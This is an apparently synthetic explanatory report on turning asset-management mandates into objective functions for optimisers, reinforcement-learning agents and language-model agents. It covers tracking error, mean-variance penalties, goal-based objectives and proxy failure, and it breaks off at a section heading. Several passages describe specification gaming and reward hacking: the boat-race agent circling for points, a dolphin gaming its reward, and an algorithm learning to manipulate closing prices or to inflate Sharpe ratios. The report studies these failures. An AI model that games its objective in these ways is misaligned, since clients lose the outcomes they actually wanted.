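# Specifying objectives for AI in asset management: turning mandates, risk budgets and client promises into algorithmic objectives

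## What does a client ask for, and what does an algorithm need to be told?

Asset managers invest money that belongs to someone else, such as a pension fund, an insurer, a charity or a private saver. The client and manager agree in words what the money is for and how much risk it may run. Algorithms have long helped choose investments, but they work from numbers or, more recently, written instructions, so somebody has to turn the client's wishes into a form they can use. AI researchers call this task specification. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines it as conveying to a learning system exactly what its designers want, and compares it with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives may differ. Asset management had this problem long before computers, because clients delegate to managers,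 and using an algorithm adds another delegation.

### The parties and their documents

The client is often an institution whose trustees act for the people who will eventually receive the money. The manager invests the money for a fee. An adviser, or investment consultant, usually helps the client write down its requirements, choose a manager and check the results. The regulator sets rules that bind all of them regardless of their contract, and some regulators now address algorithms directly. In *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, expects managers to be open with clients about AI's role in investment policy or portfolio composition.

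Two documents record what a client wants, the investment policy statement (IPS) and the mandate. An IPS sets an investor's goals, permitted assets, risk limits and horizon. Lato and Coffey (2024), in *Non-profits*, stress that it is specific to one client and also covers that client's unusual circumstances and the oversight of the whole programme. CFA Institute's *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Institutional Investors* (2010) similarly lists objectives, performance requirements, risk management and governance. A mandate is a narrower agreement that sets a particular manager's objectives and limits for investing the client's money. A large fund usually divides its money into segments, such as shares, bonds and property, and gives each segment its own mandate.

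A typical mandate names a goal, a benchmark (the index or reference portfolio against which the client will judge the manager), a horizon, the permitted assets, some risk limits, any exclusions, and what the manager must report and when. Some limits are hard constraints, which the manager may never breach, and others are soft targets, which the manager may miss if they report and justify it. The risk limits should reflect both the client's ability to bear risk and their attitude towards it, the two parts into which Financial Edge Training's *Investment Policy Statement* (2022) divides risk tolerance. A nervous client with a long horizon, for example, may be able to bear much more risk than they want to.

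The trustees of a fictional pension fund hire a manager to beat a global equity index by 1.5% a year over rolling three-year periods, with tracking error of at most 4% and without holding tobacco stocks. Understanding even this short mandate requires some of the industry's standard measures. Most of them are based on the standard deviation, which describes how widely results scatter around their average.

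| Term | Meaning | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Active return | The portfolio's return minus the benchmark's return | Portfolio 9%, index 7%: active return 2% |
| Volatility | The standard deviation of returns, usually per year | Average return 7%, volatility 15%: about two years in three fall between −8% and 22% |
| Tracking error | The standard deviation of active return, usually per year | Average active return 1.5%, tracking error 4%: in about two years in three the portfolio ends between 2.5 points behind the index and 5.5 points ahead |
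| Sharpe ratio | Average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that excess return | Return 7%, risk-free rate 3%, volatility 15%: 4 ÷ 15, or about 0.27 |
| Information ratio | Expected active return divided by tracking error | 1.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.38 |
| Drawdown | The fall in a portfolio's value from its previous peak | From a peak of €120 million to €90 million: 25% |
| Value at risk (VaR) | The loss that will not be exceeded with a stated probability over a stated period | One-month VaR of €6 million at 95%: the loss stays within €6 million in 19 months out of 20 |
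| Expected shortfall (CVaR) | The average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases | In the worst 5% of months the loss averages €9 million |

The "two years in three" figures assume that returns follow a bell curve, which real returns fit only roughly. The 4% limit in the pension mandate becomes a risk budget once the manager decides how to divide it, for example between choosing countries and choosing companies.

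### Three kinds of system

The portfolio optimiser is the oldest type of system that can receive such a mandate. Its user supplies forecasts of return and risk for each asset, a set of limits, and an objective function, which is the quantity the algorithm maximises or minimises. The program then calculates how much of each asset to hold. For the pension fund, the objective might be expected active return minus a penalty for each unit of risk, with a limit that fixes every tobacco holding at zero. Anything the trustees care about must be entered as a number or a limit before the calculation starts, or it will not affect the result.

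A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error over many runs through simulated or historical markets. After each step it receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The agent learns a rule for what to trade in each situation, rather than calculating the best portfolio from a list of forecasts. The designer's difficulty is setting a daily reward for a goal that the trustees will judge only after three years.

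A language-model agent takes its objective in words, which can be a short prompt or, in principle, the IPS itself. According to *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), the user gives an agentic system a goal, and the system breaks it into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools such as databases, checks the intermediate results and revises its approach. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) applies several such agents together to strategic asset allocation, the long-run division of a fund among asset classes. Giving the objective in words shifts part of the translation problem from the person to the model. A person writing a formula has to decide what an ambiguous phrase means, but a prompt can leave the phrase ambiguous. The model then interprets it while running, perhaps differently on different days.

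The three also occur together. For example, a language-model agent can call an optimiser as a tool and may write the optimiser's objective function itself.

### How far asset managers use them

No good recent count of portfolio optimisers exists. Naqvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Finance*, notes that investment firms have used quantitative models and machine learning in their processes for decades, and a firm that has run an optimiser since the 1990s may well not list it in a survey about AI. This is one reason to read the small numbers that follow with care.

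*AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, provides the broadest regulatory evidence. It reports a survey that ESMA and national authorities ran in the third quarter of 2025. Firms reported 836 uses of AI, live or in development. Only 19 were for portfolio optimisation and 20 for portfolio risk management, while many more were for drafting, summarising and data processing. Agentic systems made up 17% of all uses, and 5% of all uses were highly autonomous. Among investment firms and investment managers, 53% had no uses of AI.

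Reinforcement learning is rarer still. The AFM surveyed 323 Dutch firms in the first half of 2025 and found 13 that used it, or 29% of those using machine learning. These figures probably overstate its use for clients, because the sample includes proprietary traders, who trade with their own money and have no mandate to satisfy. In the same survey, 78% of firms had no plan to introduce AI agents within twelve months.

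Language models have spread much faster, mostly as assistants. Nearly 86% of the 21 French management companies in the AMF's *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026) used AI or intended to within a year. The uses closest to investing were screening, extracting and analysing financial data for human managers. Of the 131 managers in Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026), 55% had AI in at least one investment process in February 2026, but only 5% gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades (6% in another Mercer document). Morningstar, a fund research firm, found generative AI concentrated among fewer than 20 managers with established quantitative infrastructure, according to Investment Week's *AI adoption concentrated and acting as ‘accelerator’ not ‘decision-maker’ in asset management* (2026). That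 is hard to reconcile with Mercer's result unless Morningstar used a stricter definition of "adoption".

Finance as a whole seems to be further along with agents than asset managers are. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial firms were at least piloting agents, though the sample leans towards fintech companies. The regulators did their fieldwork in 2025, so current use of agents is probably higher than they found. Still, in November 2026 the traders in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

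### What the pension mandate leaves unsaid

The trustees' instruction has gaps, although it looks precise with its three numbers and a ban. An adviser could settle some of them in an afternoon, such as whether the 1.5% is before or after fees, whether the 4% limit applies to the tracking error forecast by a risk model or to the tracking error later calculated from returns, and whether "no tobacco" rules out a supermarket that sells cigarettes. If the index contains tobacco companies, the ban alone creates some tracking error.

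A harder gap to fill is how often the manager must succeed. Suppose the manager's true average active return is exactly 1.5% a year, with tracking error of 4%, and that annual active returns are independent and normally distributed. The average over three years then has a standard deviation of 4% ÷ √3, or about 2.3%. This manager has the skill the trustees are paying for, but misses the target in half of all three-year periods and trails the index in about one in four. So "beat the index by 1.5%" cannot be a hard constraint. It might mean an average over many periods or success in most periods, and an algorithm would hold different portfolios for each.

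Nor is there any limit on how bad a miss may be. Compare two strategies, both with an average active return of 1.5% and tracking error of 4%:

- Strategy A gains 5.5% on the index or loses 2.5% to it, with equal odds each year.
- Strategy B gains 2.3% in 24 years out of 25, and in the remaining year loses 18.1%.

Based on simple averages, A reaches the target in half of all three-year periods. B reaches it in 88%, because it succeeds in every period without a bad year. An algorithm that maximises the chance of meeting the target will pick B. Trustees who have to explain an 18-point loss to pensioners might well have picked A, but the mandate doesn't include that preference.

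A pension fund also has to pay the pensions it has promised. The present value of those payments, its liabilities, rises when interest rates fall. Suppose the fund has €100 million in assets and €100 million in liabilities. Over a year, the index loses 20%, the portfolio loses 17%, and falling interest rates raise the liabilities by 10%. The manager has beaten the index by three percentage points, double the target, but the fund now has €83 million to meet €110 million of liabilities, so its assets cover about 75% of what it owes.

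This omission may be sensible. The trustees may cover the liabilities with a separate bond mandate and want the equity manager to ignore them. But an algorithm given only the mandate cannot distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight, whereas an experienced human manager could ask the trustees. Some firms try to catch such gaps before modelling through a framing exercise, a structured session in which people state the real task, list what matters and test candidate objectives.

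### Goodhart's law and proxy failure

The trustees want to pay pensions, and active return over three years is a measurable proxy for that. Rudner and Toner distinguish between the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the objective the designer writes) and the revealed specification (what the system actually does). The pension fund has an extra stage, because the mandate is already a proxy before anyone writes an objective function. A programmer could therefore translate the mandate correctly and still fail the client.

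Proxy failure occurs when an algorithm improves the proxy but does not advance the client's real aim, or sets it back. A portfolio that trails the index through bad luck is not an example, because both the proxy and the client's outcome get worse. In one of Rudner and Toner's examples, a program playing a boat-racing video game learned that it could earn the most points by circling in a harbour, even though the boat repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race.

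The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This version doesn't distinguish between several problems that need different solutions.

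One problem is that the proxy leaves out something the client values, as the mandate leaves out liabilities and the size of a miss. An algorithm will then give up any amount of the missing thing for a little more of what the proxy contains. More data does not help, because the proxy still omits that quantity. Somebody has to add a term or a limit for it.

With measurement error, the proxy may be the right quantity, but nobody can observe it exactly. An algorithm that searches for the highest estimate therefore tends to find one inflated by luck. Among 100 unrelated strategies with no skill and a tracking error of 4% each, the best will typically show an active return of about 5.8% a year after three years, purely by chance. That is nearly four times the pension fund's target. After thirty years the figure would be about 1.8%. More data does help here, as does marking down results that look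 too good.

The remaining source is manipulation of the measurement itself. A manager who holds a thinly traded share can buy more of it just before the close on the last day of the quarter, which raises the closing price and the reported value of the shares already in the portfolio. An algorithm whose trades move prices could learn to do the same without anyone intending it. Rudner and Toner describe a similar case at a Mississippi dolphin pool, where a dolphin earned fish for bringing litter to its handler. It hid litter in a corner and tore off small pieces, earning a fish for each one. A longer record doesn't solve the problem, because it would also include the results of the manipulation. The solution is to have someone else do the measuring, or to use a number that the manager or algorithm being judged cannot influence.

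Real cases often mix these sources. Strategy B exploits an omission, the missing limit on large losses, but measurement error would also hide the risk of such losses. The bad year is absent from 88% of three-year records, and in those records the measured tracking error is zero.

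## How is a mandate turned into an objective function?

An optimiser cannot work on the pension mandate until somebody has made five choices and set numbers for each. All five affect what the trustees will get, though most look technical enough for a programmer to make alone.

| Choice | For the pension mandate | What supplies the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm controls | How far each share's weight differs from its weight in the index | Current holdings and index weights |
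| What it maximises | Expected active return, minus a price for risk | Return forecasts and a risk model |
| Over what horizon | Perhaps one year at a time, though the trustees judge over three | The designer |
| Which costs it counts | Bid–ask spreads, the effect of its own trades on prices, perhaps tax | Market quotes, trading volumes, tax records |
| Which limits apply | Tracking error of at most 4%, no tobacco | The mandate, the risk model and a list of tobacco companies |

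The choice of what an algorithm controls can limit which of a fund's needs it can address. An algorithm that controls only equity weights cannot buy the bonds a fund may need to match its liabilities, so this choice excludes the liabilities before anyone writes a formula.

Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, divide the numbers into data, which people observe or forecast, and parameters, which they choose. The distinction is useful here, though they admit it is not sharp. A bid–ask spread is data, but the weight given to risk is a parameter, because the right value for these trustees can't be worked out from market data.

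### Markowitz's objective and its benchmark-relative form

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed maximising a portfolio's expected return while keeping its variance, the square of its volatility, below a chosen level. A popular variant moves the risk into the objective, which becomes expected return minus a constant times variance. Both versions go by the name of mean-variance optimisation. For a manager with a benchmark, the same idea applies to active return:

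maximise a′x − λx′Σx

- x is the list of active weights, one for each share. A value of 0.02 means that the share makes up two percentage points more of the portfolio than of the index. The active weights sum to zero, because every overweight needs an underweight to pay for it.
- a is the list of forecast active returns. The prime (′) turns a column of numbers into a row, so a′x multiplies each forecast by its active weight and adds up the results. The total is the portfolio's expected active return.
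- Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each share's return varies and how closely each pair moves together. x′Σx is the variance of active return, or tracking error squared.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty, the price the objective charges for each unit of that variance.

*The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management* (Clarke, de Silva and Thorley, 2006) uses this objective, but its forecasts and covariances cover only the part of each return that market movements do not explain. The risk in its formula therefore equals tracking error only if the portfolio is as sensitive to the market as its benchmark. If the portfolio moves 1.1% for every 1% move in a market with 15% volatility, a calculated risk of 3% corresponds to a tracking error of about 3.4%.

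The objective also leaves out the risk of the index itself. A fund that copies an index with 15% volatility has no tracking error, so it incurs no penalty. Jorion's *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints* (2003) found that managers who are told only to beat a benchmark within a tracking-error limit end up with seriously inefficient portfolios, and that also limiting total volatility can improve these portfolios substantially. For clients who care about both kinds of risk, Chow's *Portfolio Selection Based on Return, Risk, and Relative Performance* (1995) combines return, variance and tracking error in one objective.

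### How much risk a penalty allows

Trustees have no feel for λ, but they can say how much tracking error they would accept, and a short derivation links the two. If the manager doubles every active weight, expected active return doubles and variance quadruples. Write t for tracking error and IR for the believed information ratio, the one that the forecasts imply for the best available mix of active weights. That mix has an expected active return of IR × t, so the objective becomes

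IR × t − λt²

A little more tracking error adds IR to the first term for each unit and takes away 2λt through the second. The best point is where these are equal:

t = IR ÷ 2λ

The optimizer chooses a tracking error equal to the forecast information ratio divided by 2λ, where λ is the penalty on active variance. If a is the vector of forecast active returns and Σ is the covariance matrix of returns, the best active weights are x = Σ⁻¹a/(2λ) and the forecast information ratio is √(a′Σ⁻¹a). These two formulas hold when the forecasts have been shifted so that the active weights sum to zero and no other limit binds.

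Suppose the pension manager expects an information ratio of 0.5 and wants tracking error of 3%, below the 4% limit. The expected active return is then 0.5 × 3%, or 1.5%, which is what the trustees asked for. The penalty must be 0.5 ÷ (2 × 0.03), or about 8.3.

The right value of λ depends on the units of return. If a colleague records a 3% return as 3 rather than 0.03 and keeps λ at 8.3, the optimiser will choose a tracking error of 0.03%, and the trustees will pay active management fees for what is almost an index fund. The value also depends on how the penalty is written. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) writes the coefficient as γ/2, so the same manager would need a γ of about 16.7.

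### Penalty, hard constraint and soft target

Now suppose that after a good year the model's forecasts imply an information ratio of 1.0. With λ unchanged, the formula gives 1.0 ÷ 16.7, so tracking error doubles to 6%, above the mandate's 4% limit. This happens because the penalty sets the trade-off between expected return and risk, while the amount of risk taken also depends on how good the forecasts appear to be.

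A hard constraint fixes the amount of risk. An optimiser that maximises expected active return subject to a 4% cap will take 4% whether the believed ratio rises to 1.0 or falls to 0.25, or even to 0.01, because the objective doesn't reward taking less risk. A cap alone is therefore a poor way to express caution about weak forecasts.

For a soft target, Boyd and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty for exceeding it. In the last column below, the penalty is 0.2 percentage points of return for each percentage point of tracking error above 4%.

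| Believed information ratio | Penalty only (λ = 8.3) | Hard 4% cap only | Penalty and hard cap | Penalty and soft 4% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 6% | 4% | 4% | 4.8% |

For this mandate, combining the penalty with the hard cap looks best because the cap limits the damage from overconfident forecasts. If the forecasts imply a ratio of 1.0 but the true ratio is still 0.5, the penalty-only portfolio has an expected active return of 3% and a risk penalty of 3%, so it scores zero on the trustees' objective, the same as the index. The capped portfolio scores 0.67%, close to the ideal portfolio's 0.75%. If the forecasts are right, the cap lowers the score from 3% to 2.67%. On these numbers, the cap is worth having if the chance of such an error exceeds one in three. This report later discusses how such errors arise and whether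 a model should forecast returns at all.

Hard constraints also have drawbacks. Boyd and colleagues point out that a tiny breach can force a lot of trading, and that several hard limits together may leave no permissible portfolio, most often in a market crisis. They would keep hard limits for a ban on short positions (bets on falling prices) and for any borrowing limit that the mandate imposes, but would soften limits that managers set for themselves, penalizing breaches in the objective instead of forbidding them. The penalty only discourages breaches, so if the mandate requires the manager to report and justify them, somebody has to build that process separately.

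A hard limit on forecast risk does not guarantee that realized risk will stay within it. When Boyd and colleagues simulated a basic Markowitz portfolio with forecast volatility capped at 10%, realized volatility was 14.5%.

### Shadow prices

The shadow price of a limit, or its Lagrange multiplier, is how much the objective improves for each small unit by which the trustees relax the limit. With only the 4% cap and a believed ratio of 0.5, one more point of tracking error adds half a point of expected active return. If the penalty also applies and the ratio is 1.0, the gain is about a third of a point at first, because the penalty offsets the rest. A limit that doesn't bind has a shadow price of zero.

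Shadow prices also show when a penalty and a constraint give the same portfolio. A cap of T on tracking error has the same effect as a penalty of IR ÷ (2T), where IR is the believed information ratio. For the 4% cap, the penalty is 6.25 when the ratio is 0.5 and 12.5 when it is 1.0. Any binding cap therefore matches some penalty on a given day, but that penalty stops matching as soon as the forecasts change. A cap acts like a penalty that rises with the believed information ratio. Rules such as a maximum number of holdings may have no matching penalty, because they leave gaps in the set of permitted portfolios.

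Shadow prices help to set the penalty for breaching a soft limit. Boyd and colleagues suggest running the optimiser on past data with hard limits and recording each limit's shadow price in every run. Setting the penalty at the 80th percentile of a limit's recorded prices should keep the portfolio within that limit very roughly 80% of the time.

Other limits in the mandate also reduce expected return, and trustees would do well to learn by how much before they sign. Clarke and colleagues measure this with a transfer coefficient, which is 1 for a manager free to hold the ideal weights and lower for one who isn't. Expected active return is this coefficient times the information ratio times tracking error. If the tobacco ban and a rule against short positions lowered the coefficient to 0.7, a manager with an information ratio of 0.5 and tracking error of 3% would have an expected active return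 of 1.05%. To expect 1.5%, the manager would need tracking error of 4.3%, which the mandate forbids.

The shadow price of a constraint depends on what the objective counts as a gain. Alankar, Maymin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach*, argue that the cost of a tracking-error cap jumps in crises, when expected returns are highest. They disclose that they work for Janus Henderson, which sells strategies of this kind. In their US data, shares returned 23.4% a year after the most volatile fifth of days and 10.6% after the calmest fifth. But volatility rose almost in step, and the Sharpe ratios were 0.94 and 0.92. Relaxing a limit in a crisis therefore added hardly any more return per unit of risk than relaxing it in a calm market. They base their case for doing so on long-run growth and recovery after losses, which the mean-variance objective does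 not include.

### An expected 1.5% is not a promised 1.5%

The manager's objective now produces an expected active return of 1.5% with a tracking error of 3%. If returns are independent and normally distributed, as before, the lower tracking error raises the chance of beating the index over three years from about 75% to 81%. The chance of reaching 1.5% is still only 50%, even though the optimiser has worked perfectly.

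The manager can improve the chance of meeting the target by taking more risk. With the information ratio still at 0.5, raising tracking error to 4% lifts the expected active return to 2% and the chance of meeting the target to 59%. At 10% tracking error, the chance is 73%. Further increases bring it closer to 81% but never reach it, so this manager could not keep a promise to succeed in nine periods out of ten at any level of risk. To succeed in four out of five within the 4% cap, the manager would need an information ratio of about 0.86.

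An objective that maximises the chance of reaching 1.5% would therefore always take more risk, and only the cap would stop it.

### Objectives built on utility or a goal

Economists usually start from expected utility. They assign each outcome a value, with each extra euro worth less than the one before, and maximise the average value. The mean-variance objective roughly corresponds to a utility of R − λR², where R is the return. Oddly, with λ at 8.3, this utility peaks at a return of 6%, so any higher return counts as worse. Boyd and colleagues reply that when returns follow a bell curve, mean-variance gives the same ranking of portfolios as an exponential utility, which always rises with return. They also say that allowing for other return distributions brings no improvement on practical problems.

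That is less reassuring for strategies A and B, compared earlier. They have the same average active return and tracking error, so mean-variance scores them equally, despite B's rare 18.1% loss. Under the matching exponential utility, A is equivalent to a guaranteed gain of about 0.3% and B to a guaranteed loss of 2.3%. A manager can build something like B by selling insurance against market crashes, so the choice of objective matters a great deal if the mandate permits that.

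Savers tend to think in goals instead. Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, showed how to maximise the probability of having a given sum by a given date. The optimal strategy closely resembles a bet that pays the whole sum or nothing. Krabichler and Wunsch (2021), in *Hedging Goals*, object that this objective treats a near miss as being as bad as ruin, so the strategy borrows more and more to reach the goal as the deadline approaches. The objective also fails to distinguish between portfolios once the goal is out of reach. In a one-period example in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (2026), a household with less than half its target cannot reach it with any permitted portfolio, so all of them are optimal, including the riskiest.

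Krabichler and Wunsch show that the obvious repair, minimising the average shortfall below the goal, leads to exactly the same strategy, at least in an idealised market with continuous trading and no costs. (They call this average "expected shortfall", but it differs from the tail measure defined earlier because it covers all outcomes and counts a success as zero.) Every missing euro counts equally, so spreading the shortfall has no benefit, and the cheapest plan is to concentrate it in the worst markets, where protection costs most. The strategy changes only if the objective penalises large shortfalls more than proportionally, for instance by squaring them.

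Their formulas illustrate the difference for a saver who has ten years left, has 80% of the money needed to secure the goal with risk-free bonds, and can invest at a Sharpe ratio of 0.27.

| Objective | Chance of reaching the goal in full | Median result, as a share of the goal | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk: hold the bonds | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Highest probability of success | 95% | 100% | 5% |
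| Smallest average shortfall | 95% | 100% | 5% |
| Smallest average squared shortfall | 0% | 93% | Under 0.1% |

Someone saving for a boat might choose the 95% chance. For a pension, minimizing the squared shortfall seems much closer to what people mean, although the resulting portfolio never quite reaches the goal and does worse than the bonds about one time in nine.

*Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts* (Das, Markowitz and colleagues, 2010) uses probability as a limit rather than as the objective. The investor seeks the highest expected return subject to, say, at most a 5% chance of a return below −10%. If returns are normal, this is equivalent to mean-variance optimisation, with the loss limit determining the penalty on variance. In an example with three assets, the resulting portfolio has an expected return of 10.2% and volatility of 12.3%. It also has a 49% chance of returning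 less than 10%, so here too the expected return is not guaranteed.

Their method assumes that people can state thresholds and probabilities better than an abstract penalty. This is plausible, but they don't test it. They estimate that a 20% error in the penalty is equivalent to losing between 0.11% and 0.23% of return. The method also shows when a request is impossible. For example, no portfolio of those assets can return at least 10% in 19 years out of 20.

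All these objectives fix a date in advance. A client who would happily retire two years later may need a different objective, such as the one in *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026), where the investor also cares how long it takes to reach the goal.

### Trading costs and taxes

The formula a′x − λx′Σx has no term for trading costs, so an optimiser that uses it will rearrange the portfolio whenever the forecasts change. In the back-test by Boyd and colleagues, which covered 74 large US shares, the basic Markowitz portfolio turned over its entire value about 1,145 times a year. It returned 3.7% a year and at one point was down 79% from its peak. A limit of 25 on annual turnover raised the return to 19.0% and cut the worst drawdown to 25%. These returns are unrealistic because the forecasts were actual future returns with noise added and the sample left out companies without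 a full price history, but the comparison still shows how much ignoring trading costs can hurt performance.

The fuller objective also subtracts trading costs and holding costs, such as the fee for borrowing a share to sell it short. Trading costs have two parts. The cost from half the bid–ask spread is proportional to the size of the trade, while the cost from moving the market price grows faster, so doubling a trade multiplies it by about 2.8. The manager can multiply each cost by a factor. Setting the trading factor at 2 rather than 1 deliberately overstates trading costs to discourage trading.

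Trading costs have to match the horizon over which the objective counts returns. Suppose buying and later selling a share costs 0.5%, and the share's expected active return is 2% a year. An objective with a one-month horizon compares the 0.5% cost with an expected gain of 0.17% and rejects the trade. Over a year, the expected gain is 2%, and the same trade looks worthwhile.

The objective has no term for tax. This doesn't matter for a tax-exempt pension fund, but it might for a private saver. If a share bought for €100 is now worth €150 and the tax on gains is 20%, selling it incurs €10 of tax, or 6.7% of the position. Some of that tax would have fallen due later anyway, so the cost of selling now depends on when the client would otherwise have sold. To account for this, an optimiser needs the purchase price of each holding and the client's tax position as inputs, which a return forecast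 doesn't include.

### One period at a time

A client's wealth compounds, but a one-period objective uses the average return. An investment that gains 50% one year and loses 40% the next has an average return of 5% but leaves the client 10% poorer. Long-run growth is approximately the average return minus half the variance.

That suggests maximising growth, which means setting λ to one half. With an information ratio of 0.5, the formula then gives a tracking error of 50%. Almost no trustees would tolerate that, so they still need to be asked how much risk they can bear, even when the horizon is long.

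A performance ratio based on periodic returns can also miss differences in final wealth and drawdown. Alankar and colleagues simulated a mix of 70% shares and 30% bonds from late 2003 to early 2026, and two versions with added equity risk, one at a constant rate and one that varied with market volatility. All three had Sharpe ratios of about 0.54. The plain mix grew to 6.6 times its starting value, the constant version to 7.9 and the varying one to 8.6. Their worst one-year drawdowns were 38%, 41% and 43%, respectively. Much of the extra wealth came from holding more shares in a period when shares did well. A client might reasonably prefer any of the three, but their Sharpe ratios are too similar to guide the choice.

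Boyd and colleagues report that the one-period method, which optimises afresh each period, usually does about as well as planning a whole sequence of trades, except in cases such as moving a portfolio from one manager to another. This finding concerns how efficiently the method achieves risk-adjusted return, but a client may have a goal that can't be expressed as a sum of results from each period.

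The pension mandate is an example, because the trustees judge a three-year average. If the manager has only matched the index for two years, the portfolio must beat it by 4.5% in the third year to average 1.5%. With an information ratio of 0.5, the chance of doing so is 16% at 3% tracking error and 27% at the 4% cap. A manager who has instead beaten the index by 3% in both years can hold the index and be certain of meeting the target. An objective that maximises the chance of meeting the target would therefore raise tracking error to the cap in the first case and cut it to zero in the second, whereas the one-period penalty would keep it at 3% in both. The trustees' wording implies maximising that chance, but the steady 3% probably suits their interests better. The same conflict arises when a reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward for each day of those three years.

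## What goes wrong when an algorithm maximises a performance measure?

An objective function always leaves out some of what a client values, and even a small omission can do a lot of harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when that harm has no limit. In its model, a principal values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but resources are scarce, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The principal gives an algorithm a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. The algorithm then improves the proxy for as long as it can.

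Their example is a content recommender, but the same arithmetic applies to a fund. Suppose trustees value active return, closeness to the index, ease of selling and protection against crashes. They score each from zero upwards and care about the total, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best fund scores 5 on everything, for a total of 20. An algorithm starts with a cautious fund that scores 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and maximises only the first two scores. The total climbs to 20 as the fund reaches 5 on everything, so trustees who checked at that point would be very pleased. As the algorithm continues, the total drops to 14.1 and the last two scores fall to zero.

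As with the gaps in the pension mandate, the algorithm gives up everything the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens whenever the process settles. They also prove that the principal's total can fall below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse for the principal. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

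Portfolios meet these assumptions only in part. Investors often earn a higher return for bearing illiquidity or crash risk, so an optimiser can raise return by accepting more of either. Other omissions may do no harm. An optimiser whose objective leaves out the tobacco ban could still end up with less tobacco than the index, depending on its forecasts. The floors also vary between portfolios. A fund that holds large listed shares without borrowing can lose only what it has invested, and its holdings stay fairly easy to sell. Borrowing, short positions and options lower the floors, so a hard limit on instruments gives some protection even against omissions nobody has noticed.

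One remedy in the model is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult when these attributes are many and unknown. A tracking-error cap does this roughly, by keeping the fund's returns near the index's, but it misses anything that past returns don't reveal. Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the time. This is guaranteed to help only if the algorithm sacrifices nothing needlessly and moves slowly compared with the reviews. Quarterly reviews could catch a gradual loss of liquidity, but a crash can do all its damage between two reviews. Combining the remedies leads to the best possible outcome in the model, but requires both sets of assumptions.

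### Raising a Sharpe ratio without skill

Like the mean-variance objective, the Sharpe ratio ignores the shape of the return distribution and counts an unusually good year as risk. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined an analyst who always knows which companies in each industry will do better. The analyst's combined portfolio would have returned between 46% and 101% in every year from 1981 to 1999, with a Sharpe ratio of 4.26. A fund that earned 1% above the risk-free rate with volatility of 0.2% would have a higher Sharpe ratio, at 5.

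A manager can therefore raise the Sharpe ratio by selling call options, which let the buyer purchase shares at a fixed price. This earns a fee but gives up large gains. Selling put options, which let the buyer sell shares at a fixed price, earns another fee but brings large losses if the market crashes. Goetzmann and colleagues calculated the best mix of options for an index with a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling calls alone raised the ratio to 0.731, and selling both calls and puts raised it to 0.743, close to the maximum of 0.748 for any strategy based on the index. A manager would need about two more percentage points of return a year to reach that maximum without selling options.

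They also describe a similar pattern at a real fund, Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. The ratio was apparently high in part because the fund sold puts on US share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

Another way to raise the overall Sharpe ratio is to adjust risk according to the record so far, regardless of the client's needs. Suppose a manager can expect a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from now on. If the past ratio is 1.0, the manager gets the best overall ratio by aiming for about half the past average excess return. If the past ratio is 0.3, the target rises to 3.2 times the past average, and if the past average is negative, the more borrowing the better.

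Managers can also manipulate the measurement itself. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes how managers who hold rarely traded assets can spread a loss over several reports. If a fund reports the average of this year's and last year's returns, and true returns are independent, its reported volatility falls by 29% and its Sharpe ratio rises by 41%. An optimiser given smoothed returns will buy too much of the asset, even if no one intends to deceive the client.

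Some algorithms are already trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio. *DeePM* (2026), a deep-learning system for macro investing, does so on the grounds that a portfolio manager's mandate is to maximise return per unit of risk. *Deep Learning for Options Trading* (2024) uses the same objective to trade straddles, which combine a call and a put. An algorithm that can sell straddles may learn the strategy above if its training data contain no crash. The ratio can mislead even without options. Cvitanić, Lazrak and Tan Wang (2007), in *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings*, found that managers who maximise it over a short horizon significantly harm investors with a longer one.

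### A manipulation-proof measure, and what it misses

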